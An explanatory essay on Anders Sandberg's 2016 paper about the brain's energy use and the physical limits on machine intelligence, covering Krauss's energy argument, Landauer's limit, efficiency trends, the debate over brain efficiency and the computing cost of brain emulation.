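# Anders Sandberg's "Energetics of the Brain and AI" and the physical limits on machine intelligence

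## The report and the argument it answered

Anders Sandberg published the short paper *Energetics of the Brain and AI* in February 2016, while he was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked whether the human brain's energy use gives any reason to doubt that artificial intelligence is feasible, and concluded that it does not. The brain thinks on about 20 watts, but a machine of a different design might need far more or far less power.

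Sandberg adapted *Energetics of the brain and AI* from a post of the same name on his blog, and the Sapience Project, a London think tank, published it. The post answered Lawrence Krauss, a theoretical physicist who had argued that thinking machines are well out of reach for now because of the energy they would need. Krauss's essay was one of many responses to the website Edge.org's 2015 question, which asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, drew Sandberg's attention to the essay. Energy was an unusual ground for scepticism at the time. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed nine of his own replies to critics, and only the one to Krauss concerned power requirements.

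### Units and terms

Energy is measured in joules and power in watts. A device that draws one watt uses one joule every second. The quantities below range from the 10 or 20 watts a brain uses, through kilowatts (thousands of watts), megawatts (millions) and gigawatts (billions), to terawatts (TW, trillions), the scale of humanity's total power use. Electricity statistics usually give energy per year instead. One petawatt-hour (PWh) a year, averaged over the year's 8,766 hours, is about 0.11 TW.

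A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such steps a machine performs each second. Multiplying that rate by the energy per operation gives the machine's power. For example, a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at one nanojoule (nJ, a billionth of a joule) per operation uses a million watts. Nearly every calculation in the dispute is some version of this multiplication. The calculations use "operation" loosely, since a processor step, a FLOP and an event in a brain are different things. Sandberg acknowledged this and offered his comparisons only as order-of-magnitude estimates (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

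The events that matter in a brain are spikes and the signals they trigger at synapses. A spike is a brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its output fibre (the axon), and a synapse is a junction through which that spike affects another neuron. Sandberg assumed about 100 billion neurons and about 8,000 synapses per neuron. Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain's behaviour in software by simulating its parts. Sandberg distinguished it from what he called de novo AI, which engineers design from scratch without copying a brain.

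Physics sets a floor under the cost of one kind of step. When a computer erases a bit, it forces a memory that could have been in either of two states into a single fixed one, and nobody can recover the earlier state from the later. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that such a step must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 K, the Landauer limit is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J. A reversible computer, which takes only steps it can undo, would escape the limit, but Sandberg noted that correcting errors still uses energy.

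### Krauss's calculation

Krauss (2015) made the argument in *What, Me Worry?* with a thought experiment. A computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind, built from the electronics of the day, would draw more than 10 TW, within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. A brain draws about 10 W, so the computer would be less efficient by a factor of 10¹². Since 2⁴⁰ is just over 10¹², closing the gap would require efficiency to double forty times. Krauss estimated that it had doubled about every three years over the previous decade, a rate at which forty doublings would take 120 years. He added that each doubling takes a fairly radical change in technology, so forty were very unlikely unless computers began to compute in an essentially different way.

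Krauss drew a milder conclusion from this than the numbers suggest. He thought that thinking machines would need a new architecture and would not arrive soon, but he could imagine no other obstacle in principle to a truly self-aware one. Others have since drawn much stronger conclusions from the same kind of argument. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Stiefel and Coggan call the energy needs of semiconductor computing a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" to any artificial general intelligence. They multiply their energy estimate further for a superintelligence because they argue it would have to outdo a large population rather than one brain.

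Krauss's arithmetic is correct from the 10 TW figure onwards, but he gave neither the number of operations the brain performs nor the energy each one takes, so a reader cannot tell where the figure came from. His estimate of 120 years also depends on an unstated premise, that a machine must use as little power as a brain before it can compete with one. A machine that drew a million times the 10 watts Krauss gave for the brain would need 10 megawatts, which a single power station could supply.

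### Sandberg's reply

Sandberg began with three objections that do not concern the numbers. One was that few AI developers, if any, think they must keep to current architectures. This is true, but Krauss had said much the same.

The objection about timing has more force. Sandberg pointed out that the people who worry about superintelligence are mostly agnostic about when it will come. They expect it to be so hard to give an AI values that fit with human ones that the problem needs work even if the AI is a long way off. So Krauss could be right about the 120 years and still be wrong to find them reassuring. (A delay of a century would surely make the work less urgent, though, so something of Krauss's comfort survives.)

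Sandberg also objected to Krauss's use of the word "consciousness". Krauss had said that computers were unlikely to compete with it in the near term. A machine probably does not need consciousness to be good at reaching goals, and Sandberg suspected that the word stood for something equally vague, like "mind" or "common sense". His objection clarifies the dispute but does not affect Krauss's energy estimate, which was based on storage and processing.

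Sandberg's numerical objection is to the 10 TW figure itself. Krauss had named no model of the brain, so Sandberg worked backwards from the figure to the one it implied. He estimated that the world's computers use an average of 25 nJ per operation. At that rate, 10 TW would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is what a brain must perform if a computer needs 10 TW to match it. Most published estimates of the brain's processing rate are lower. The only one Sandberg found in the same range came from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who had argued that the brain's computing elements far outnumber its neurons and might even be individual protein molecules.

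Sandberg's blog post also argues from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. Sandberg took a GPU to perform about 10¹¹ FLOP/s on 100 W, or 1 nJ per FLOP. At that efficiency, Krauss's 10 TW would imply a brain of 10²² FLOP/s, and one GPU would be a hundred-billionth of a brain. Yet GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well, which is a small part of what a brain does but hardly that small. GPUs may do this task more efficiently than neurons do, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about brains. But Krauss's argument would still fail, because a machine could then match the brain at a task without matching its operations.

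More generally, Sandberg wrote that assuming a rate for the brain and then calculating the energy required "will give you any answer you want". In a later study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second could do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. In the published report, Sandberg used a better figure for GPUs, 0.04 nJ per operation. At that figure, Carlsmith's computer would need 40 kW, about what thirty American households draw, rather than 10 TW.

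### The 2.5 terawatts

Sandberg got the 25 nJ in his reply by dividing the power drawn by the world's computers, which he gave as 2.5 TW, by the 10²⁰ operations they perform per second. The 2.5 TW is almost certainly a slip. He was summarising his earlier post, *Energy requirements of the singularity* (2015), which puts general-purpose computing at about 1 PWh a year and world electricity production at somewhat above 22 PWh. Since 22 PWh a year is an average of 2.5 TW, he seems to have used the world's whole electricity output as the figure for computers. The correct figure is 0.11 TW.

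Independent estimates agree with the smaller number. Ericsson's *The future carbon footprint of the ICT and EM sectors* puts the entire information and communication sector's electricity use in 2015 at 800 terawatt-hours, or 3.6% of the world's electricity, an average of 0.09 TW. Even with the growth of AI, computing still uses far less than 2.5 TW. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts data centres' use in 2024 at around 415 terawatt-hours, or 0.05 TW, and the IEA expects about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 0.11 TW.

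With 0.11 TW in place of 2.5, the average operation uses about 1.1 nJ. This correction helps Sandberg's argument, because ten terawatts would then support about 9 × 10²¹ operations per second, so Krauss's figure implies a brain that performs more than twenty times as many operations per second as Sandberg thought. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second. A 10 W brain working at the implied rate would also use only about 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ J per operation, which is below the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at body temperature. Krauss may have had in mind machines that use more energy per operation than the world's average computer, in which case his figure implies a lower rate for the brain.

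The table multiplies three assumed rates for the brain by the three costs per operation.

| Operations per second | At 25 nJ (Sandberg's average) | At 1.1 nJ (corrected average) | At 0.04 nJ (Sandberg's GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 25 MW | 1.1 MW | 40 kW |
| 10¹⁸ | 25 GW | 1.1 GW | 40 MW |
| 10²¹ | 25 TW | 1.1 TW | 40 GW |

Krauss's figure of 10 TW is near the top of a range whose highest value is more than 600 million times its lowest, and most of that spread comes from ignorance about the brain.

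### How fast efficiency improves

Sandberg also disputed Krauss's figure for Koomey's law, but Krauss's figure was closer for the period he was discussing. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observed trend that the number of computations per joule doubles at a regular interval. Sandberg gave the interval as 1.57 years, "not 3 years as Krauss says". That was the average since the beginning of the computer age, whereas Krauss was discussing the previous decade, when progress had slowed. Ten months before Sandberg's paper appeared, Koomey had reported a doubling time of 2.7 years after 2000 in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"* (2015). In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016), he gave 2.6 years and attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the long period in which engineers could shrink transistors without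 packing more heat into each square millimetre of chip.

Koomey and Sam Naffziger, of the chipmaker AMD, calculated in the magazine *Electronic Design* that efficiency grows 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every year and a half, but only 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. Forty doublings take 63 years at Sandberg's rate, 104 at Koomey's later rate and 120 at Krauss's. Naffziger and Koomey found that server efficiency doubled every 2.9 years between 2009 and 2016, which rounds to Krauss's figure.

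All these rates describe computers at full output. Naffziger and Koomey also measured the same servers' efficiency in typical use, which doubled every 1.7 years, much closer to Sandberg's figure. But those gains came largely from wasting less power during idle time, which is how most computers spend nearly all their time. A computer that had to keep pace with a brain all day would benefit little from those savings, so the slower full-output rate is the relevant one for Krauss's argument.

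Later records also fit the slower rate. In *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), a study of supercomputers, the best machines improved from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, doubling about every 2.6 years. AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that their efficiency doubles every two years. At that rate, forty doublings would take 80 years.

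Efficiency may not be able to double forty times. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the trend is flattening as chips approach the floor for CMOS, the standard transistor technology, at roughly 10⁻¹³ J per operation, and going much further will take new devices and materials. That floor is about thirteen doublings from the corrected average of 1.1 nJ. Krauss was therefore right that conventional computers could not improve by a factor of 10¹², but they may not have to. If 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough, Sandberg's 40 kW machine needed twelve doublings to reach 10 W, which would take about 31 years at Koomey's later rate. At the CMOS floor, the same machine would draw 100 W.

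## Evidence from physics: how much computing a watt allows

### The brain's Landauer budget

Sandberg also asked how much computing the brain's 20 watts could support. Dividing the brain's power by the Landauer limit gives the largest number of bits it can erase per second. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, he put the limit at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ J at body temperature and calculated a maximum of 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second, or about 20 million per synapse.

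Sandberg's figure for the energy needed to erase one bit is too low by a factor of 2.3. It equals kT times the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301), but Landauer's formula uses the natural logarithm (0.693). With the correct value of 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J, the brain can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or about 8 million per second for each synapse.

Most of Sandberg's conclusions still hold after the correction. The budget is still only a few orders of magnitude above many estimates of the brain's processing rate, as he observed. The median of the estimates he cited from the research group AI Impacts, 10¹⁸ operations per second, is nearly four orders of magnitude below the corrected figure. The margin he found between a synapse and a computer simulation of one shrinks from a factor of about 17 to about 7. The correction matters most for the highest estimates. Sandberg had once used 10²² to 10²⁵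 FLOP/s for a brain, "just to be on the safe side", and the bottom of that range fits the old budget but not the new one. The brain cannot be erasing that many bits per second, though a computer might still need that many operations per second to simulate it.

Carlsmith asked David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, whether this kind of division is legitimate. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert accepted it as a first-pass upper bound, but not one a physics journal would publish. Landauer's original formula covers a bit that is equally likely to be in either state and exchanges heat with a single reservoir. The modern version sets the minimum energy at kT times the drop in entropy. A brain keeps taking in new information while its total entropy hardly changes, so a rigorous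 calculation would have to track the entropy drop at each step. It would also have to account for correlations between distant bits. Wolpert thought such a calculation would take a large research project. The simple division would be right for a brain that did one computation at a time, each starting from fresh input.

Wolpert also expects the budget to greatly overestimate what the brain does, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. The physicist Jess Riedel agrees, and in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) he gives the example of biological systems that use gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. But biology can do much better. Wolpert and his co-authors found that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit.

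Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, compared the budget to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. But he told Open Philanthropy that such a limit is useful for countering the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

### One bit per spike

Sandberg's second calculation starts from the rate at which a brain loses information. Take two nearly identical states of a network of neurons. In some directions the difference between them grows and in others it shrinks, in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the Lyapunov exponent for that direction. If λ is 0.69 per second, the difference doubles every second. Someone who knew the state to a fixed precision would then lose one bit of knowledge about it each second. The Kolmogorov–Sinai (KS) entropy is the total rate of this loss, and it is at most the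 sum of the positive exponents:

h ≤ Σ λᵢ, over all λᵢ > 0

Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, calculated all the exponents for simulated networks of thousands of "theta neurons". In this simple model, a neuron's state is a position on a circle, and the neuron fires each time its state passes a certain point. Excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled, so the neurons fired irregularly, as they do in the cortex. The positive exponents added up to about one bit per neuron per spike. Monteforte and Wolf were interested in what this meant for perception. A spike in the sensory cortex carries only about one bit of information about a stimulus, so at that rate of loss, spike patterns could not preserve the information for long.

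Sandberg used the result to estimate the minimum heat the brain must produce. A hundred billion neurons, each firing once a second, would lose 10¹¹ bits per second. Losing them requires at least 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W at his value for the limit, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W at the correct value. The brain uses about 11 orders of magnitude more power than either figure, and Sandberg called the bound very weak.

### Why this entropy does not measure erasure

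KS entropy is the wrong quantity for a bound of this kind. Erasure merges different states into one, which is described by the negative exponents, while the positive exponents describe nearby states moving apart. Sandberg mentioned both processes and said that contraction throws away information about where the system started, but he added up only the positive exponents.

Either process can occur without the other. In a gas of perfectly elastic balls, the motion is chaotic but frictionless. Its KS entropy is positive, yet a set of possible states always keeps the same total volume, so no states merge. *Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy-Rate vs. Physical Entropy* notes that the physical entropy of such systems stays constant unless one blurs the description of the state. Monteforte and Wolf themselves found the opposite case in *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), where they simulated "leaky integrate-and-fire"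 neurons, a model that leaves out the instability that starts a real spike. With many connections per neuron, every exponent approached −1/τ, where τ is the time a neuron's voltage takes to settle. Nearby states merged constantly while the KS entropy was zero, so Sandberg's method would set no minimum on the heat.

The figure of one bit per spike also depends on how sharply a spike begins. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) modified the theta neuron so that they could adjust the sharpness of spike onset. As they made the onset sharper, the entropy rate fell, although the pattern of spikes hardly changed. In networks dominated by inhibition, the entropy rate eventually reached zero. It also fell in a model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses. Sandberg's calculation could therefore give very different results for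 two networks with nearly the same firing.

Physicists who connect Lyapunov exponents with heat generally use all the exponents. Engelken and colleagues note that the average of all the exponents gives the rate at which the volume of possible states contracts. *Nonequilibrium and Irreversibility* (2025) calls the average contraction the "entropy creation rate". But according to *On thermostats and entropy production*, contraction equals entropy production in some models and has no fixed relation to it in others. The case for linking KS entropy to heat is weaker still, because *The production rate of the coarse grained Gibbs entropy* gives examples in which KS entropy does not match the growth of entropy in a coarse description of the system.

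Contraction in the integrate-and-fire model gives a higher figure. If τ is 10 milliseconds, each neuron loses about 144 bits per second, and 100 billion neurons would have to release at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ W of heat. That is more than a hundred times Sandberg's corrected figure, though still almost nine orders of magnitude below 20 W. The model gives each neuron a single variable and ignores the ions and molecules that carry out the work, so this minimum applies to the model and may be far too low for a brain.

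Sandberg's two calculations differ so much because they define an operation differently, one counting every erasure that 20 W could power and the other counting one bit for each spike. The table divides the same 20 W among three kinds of event, assuming that each neuron fires once a second and reaches 8,000 synapses.

| Event counted as one operation | Events per second | Energy per event | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
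|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ J | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Signal at a synapse | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 8 × 10⁶ |
| Erasure at the limit | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1 |

Sandberg thought it reasonable to treat each spike as one irreversible yes-or-no decision, which would put the brain 11 orders of magnitude from the physical limit. If the useful work happens at the synapses instead, the gap is about seven orders of magnitude, and it is smaller still if each synapse does something harder than handling one bit.

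### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and computer hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the synapses do that, and that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a machine of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had put the gap at about six orders of magnitude. Both thought the gap affects how far AI could improve. If the brain is near the limit, conventional chips will have little room left to improve by the time AI matches it. A large gap would leave room for rapid gains after that point.

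Cannell first estimates the energy needed for a reliable bit. Heat flips a bit held by only kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), almost half the time, so the bit is useless. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%, and a reliable bit takes about 1 eV, some fifty times the Landauer limit. He then treats a wire or axon as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that must each use this much energy to pass a bit along. For all the brain's wiring, at 10 bits per second, this comes to about 1 W. Finally, he treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier. To match 8-bit precision, it must average out the noise of about 100,000 charge carriers, which adds between 0.1 and 1 W for the whole brain. The total is roughly a tenth of the 10 W that Cannell assumes the brain uses.

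Sandberg adds the condition about size because a smaller brain would need less wire. But he thinks heat prevents much shrinking. Without active cooling, a brain a tenth as wide using the same power would reach about 1,180 K.

A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three parts. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analogue. Cannell's synapse needs about 6,000 eV for an 8-bit multiplication, while the reply puts the minimum for a digital multiplication below 0.32 eV. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

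Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which, like brains, throw away all the energy of each bit. He accepted that reversible machines could eventually do better, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This concedes the point about physics and leaves a claim about engineering, whose strength depends on how hard the alternatives are to build.

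Cannell's limit does not follow from physics even for ordinary wires, as Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage. Chips use the transistor's voltage in their wires too because that is easy, so the wires lose nearly a million times more energy than necessary. Byrnes lists several ways to run wires at low voltage, some of which have worked in the laboratory, but he does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

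The strongest counterexample came from a prize contest on Cannell's claims. One entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose about 0.05 femtojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J) per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules. The organiser, a self-described layman who had been sympathetic to Cannell, called the tile model "likely invalid" in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The example refutes Cannell's general law, but a coaxial cable is much too thick for a chip or a brain, so it doesn't show that anyone can build better microscopic wires.

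### Reversible computing

Wolpert doubts that reversible computing gets around the limit. A reversible machine has to store the information it needs to undo its steps. Reusing the machine means clearing those records and the old input, and he argues that this uses up the energy the machine saved.

The physicist Charles Bennett described a way around most of this problem in 1973. The machine records each step as it computes, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards until the record is gone. Only the input and the answer remain to be erased. For a long calculation, these may contain far fewer bits than the number of steps, so most of the saving remains. The method needs roughly twice as many steps and a great deal of memory, since the record can grow as long as the calculation.

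Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. In September 2025, the London company Vaire Computing announced results from its first test chip, Ice River. The chip recovered energy in a bank of capacitors and in a shift register, a simple circuit that passes bits along a line. Vaire has not yet shown the chip computing with reversible logic gates, but it plans a processor for running AI models in 2027.

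Superconducting devices come closer to the Landauer limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip at −269 °C (about 4 K). The limit is proportional to temperature, so it is some 75 times lower there than in the brain. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat out, and even a perfect one uses enough work to bring the total back up to the room-temperature limit. Sandberg wrote that cryogenically cooled computers could do much better than the brain's limit, but for irreversible operations that is true only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space. On Earth, a cold computer can still waste far less energy than today's chips.

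### A ceiling for conventional machines

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use Landauer's limit to estimate the maximum energy efficiency of AI hardware. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. They assume that each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and they round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above their estimate of about 10¹³ for today's chips. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be sufficient to match a brain. That would take 33 microwatts at the limit and 100 W at the efficiency of today's chips.

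Davidson and colleagues do not give the precision behind their figure for today's chips. If it differs from the precision assumed for the ceiling, the ceiling would change little, halving with 16-bit numbers or doubling with 4-bit numbers. But precision has a large effect on the apparent rate of progress. Sandberg's GPU managed 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule on 32-bit numbers, so 10¹³ is a 400-fold improvement in about nine years. Epoch AI's doubling time of two years would give only about a 23-fold improvement over the same period. Much of the difference probably comes from using shorter numbers and circuits specialised for AI.

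The allowance of 10 erasures looks too small for a conventional chip. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, its circuit ordinarily produces 64 one-bit products and adds them up. It overwrites these products, along with the sums and carries, and so erases roughly a hundred bits. To erase only 10, the multiplier would have to clear its intermediate results reversibly. Otherwise, the limit on computing per watt is about ten times lower, which leaves room for five or six orders of magnitude of improvement. Davidson and colleagues expect the current kind of chip to achieve only about two of these, based on an estimate from Epoch AI.

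They estimate more room for improvement in software, about 13 orders of magnitude, but on much weaker grounds. They start from an estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. They put training for GPT-6, which did not yet exist, at 10²⁹ FLOP by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were as useful in the model as in a brain, software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person. They add 4 to 12 more orders for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, citing a forthcoming estimate by Davidson, and take the midpoint of the total. For software, no physical law corresponds to Landauer's limit. The first five orders also depend on a guess about one future model. If they had assumed a hundred times less training compute, the gap would be three orders. Davidson and colleagues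 call the work a rough research note.

### Energy per unit of intelligence

All these limits concern operations, and none of them gives the number of operations that intelligence requires. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to connect the two. He defines a system's intelligence I as a weighted sum of its scores on a set of tasks, and divides its power P by that sum. He then assumes that intelligence can be at most proportional to the number of irreversible bit operations N, so that I ≤ αN. From this he derives a minimum:

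P / I ≥ F kT ln 2 / (ατ)

Here τ is the time taken and F is the hardware's overhead, the factor by which its energy use exceeds the Landauer minimum. The constant α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. A designer can therefore save energy by building less wasteful hardware (a lower F) or by finding algorithms that do more with each irreversible operation (a higher α).

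The formula follows from the assumption, which is doubtful. Perrier argues that planning is irreversible because an agent merges possible histories and overwrites its memory. But Bennett's method shows that a machine can explore many possibilities and then undo the work, so the number of erasures need not grow with the amount of thinking. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversibility holds. The measure also depends on which tasks one includes and how one weights them.

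Perrier gives no value for α and leaves tests on real hardware to a later paper. He ranks brain-like chips ahead of GPUs, and GPUs ahead of ordinary processors, based on assumed overheads rather than measurements. Without a value for α, no one can use the formula to calculate an AI's power requirement from a brain's 20 watts.

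## Evidence from neurons and simulations: what running a brain would cost

### How the brain spends its energy

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing power in 1989 from the energy needed to send a spike. A fatty sheath insulates many axons, and the spike jumps between gaps in the sheath called nodes of Ranvier. Merkle assumed 10 W of usable power and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J per jump, which allows 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, he took this to be roughly the number of synaptic operations and settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Equating jumps with synaptic operations is the weak step, because a long axon has more nodes than a short one but carries the same signal.

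The physicist Karlheinz Meier estimated the energy used by spikes and synaptic signals separately, assuming 10¹¹ spikes per second at 10⁻¹⁰ J each and 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second at 10⁻¹⁴ J each. Both come to 10 W, which together account for the brain's 20 W. Counting molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel, gives the same energies. A spike uses about 10⁹ molecules and a synaptic signal about 10⁵, at 10⁻¹⁹ J per molecule.

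Sandberg compared this with an energy budget that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003. In Sandberg's reading, neurons use 28% of the brain's energy to maintain their resting potential (the voltage across a cell's membrane when it isn't firing), and the supporting glial cells use another 10% to maintain theirs. Spikes use about 13%. Releasing and recycling chemical transmitters at synapses and moving calcium together use about 1%.

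Lennie's shares give spikes 13 times as much energy as synapses, which is far from an even split, though Sandberg called it "not too far" from Meier's even one. Meier's spikes and synapses use the entire 20 W and leave nothing for resting potentials, whereas Lennie's shares would give spikes 2.6 W and synapses 0.2 W. The comparison is a little unfair to Meier, because Lennie's 1% for synapses does not obviously include the energy a receiving neuron uses to pump out the ions that each signal lets in. If synaptic signalling used only 0.2 W in total, each signal would use about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J. That is five orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, compared with seven if synapses used all 20 W.

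Energy also limits how often neurons can fire. Each spike lets ions through the membrane, and the cell must burn ATP to pump them back, so a neuron uses more energy the more often it fires. Sandberg calculated that an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he thought even that figure was optimistic. Recordings are mostly consistent with this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for the human cortex and hippocampus.

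Sandberg concluded that no more than 1% of neurons can fire at once, and that the brain probably uses a sparse code, in which few neurons are active at a time. A sparse code conveys more information per spike. If exactly one neuron in a group of 100 fires, its identity conveys log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, with one spike. If exactly 50 fire, the pattern can convey about 96 bits, or only 1.9 bits per spike.

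Sending signals along axons also takes a lot of energy. Sandberg cites a figure of about 5 nJ for sending a spike along one centimetre of uninsulated axon. If 10¹¹ neurons each fired once a second, they would use 500 W for every centimetre of such axon that each neuron had. The brain avoids this with insulation, more efficient ion currents and probably clever coding.

### Counting signals instead of arithmetic

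The resources that wiring requires are one reason to measure a brain by its communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures it in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of a supercomputer benchmark that times a search through a large random network. The brain's equivalent is the number of signals its synapses carry each second. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per neuron per second, this gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer in late 2014 reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

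AI Impacts argues that the brain's communication is easier to estimate than its computation, because spikes carry most of its long-distance messages and nobody knows how to count the operations inside a neuron. It estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and guessed that this would fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years.

The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons and equates a spike with one step of the benchmark. Nodes in the benchmark also have far fewer connections than neurons, 32 on average rather than thousands. The figure is best read as the minimum communication needed for a simulation that tracks every connection and spike.

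### Two ways to simulate a neuron

The arithmetic in such a simulation depends on how it models each neuron. Sandberg compared two models. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived theirs from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. It calculates the voltage V across a patch of membrane from the currents through it:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the input current. The three other terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each has a maximum conductance g and a voltage E at which the current stops flowing. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the ion channels' gates are open. Each gate has its own equation, with opening and closing rates that depend on the voltage, and calculating those rates accounts for much of the computation. Simulating one millisecond takes about 1,200 FLOP.

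Eugene Izhikevich's model reproduces the pattern of spikes without the ion channels:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts and u is a recovery variable that lowers it again. When v reaches 30, the neuron has fired, so the program resets v to c and adds d to u. Changing a, b, c and d produces steady firing, bursts and many other patterns. Simulating one millisecond takes 13 FLOP, about 90 times less than with the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

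That saving may disappear when the simulation must be accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the Izhikevich model needs 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond in a coarse simulation, but hundreds or thousands with finer time steps. The model's behaviour can also change with the step size.

Sandberg used the amount of computation the Hodgkin–Huxley model requires to argue that synapses are efficient. He treated each synapse as one patch of membrane and found that simulating it takes 1.2 million FLOP per second. By the corrected Landauer calculation, a synapse's share of the brain's power could erase only about 7 times that many bits per second. If each FLOP erased ten bits, a computer at the Landauer limit would need more power than the brain to run the simulation.

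This comparison is between the limit and what one way of simulating a synapse requires, so it does not show that synapses are efficient. A wasteful simulation makes the synapse seem efficient. With Izhikevich's model at each synapse, the ratio would be about 640.

### The price of an emulation

The table gives the power needed to run three versions of a human brain in real time. It uses Sandberg's figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron. The middle row follows Zanichelli and colleagues, who use neurons with five compartments (separately simulated patches of membrane) as an example of moderate complexity. The last column is based on an assumed ten erasures per FLOP.

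| Model | FLOP/s | 2015 GPU, 0.04 nJ per FLOP | Recent chips, 10¹³ FLOP per joule | Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, one per neuron | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 52 kW | 130 W | 39 µW |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments per neuron | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 24 MW | 60 kW | 18 mW |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one per synapse | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 38 GW | 96 MW | 28 W |

The choice of model changes the power by a factor of about 700,000, while chip improvements since 2015 change it by a factor of 400. The 10¹³ figure probably also depends on low-precision numbers, which may not be accurate enough for the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

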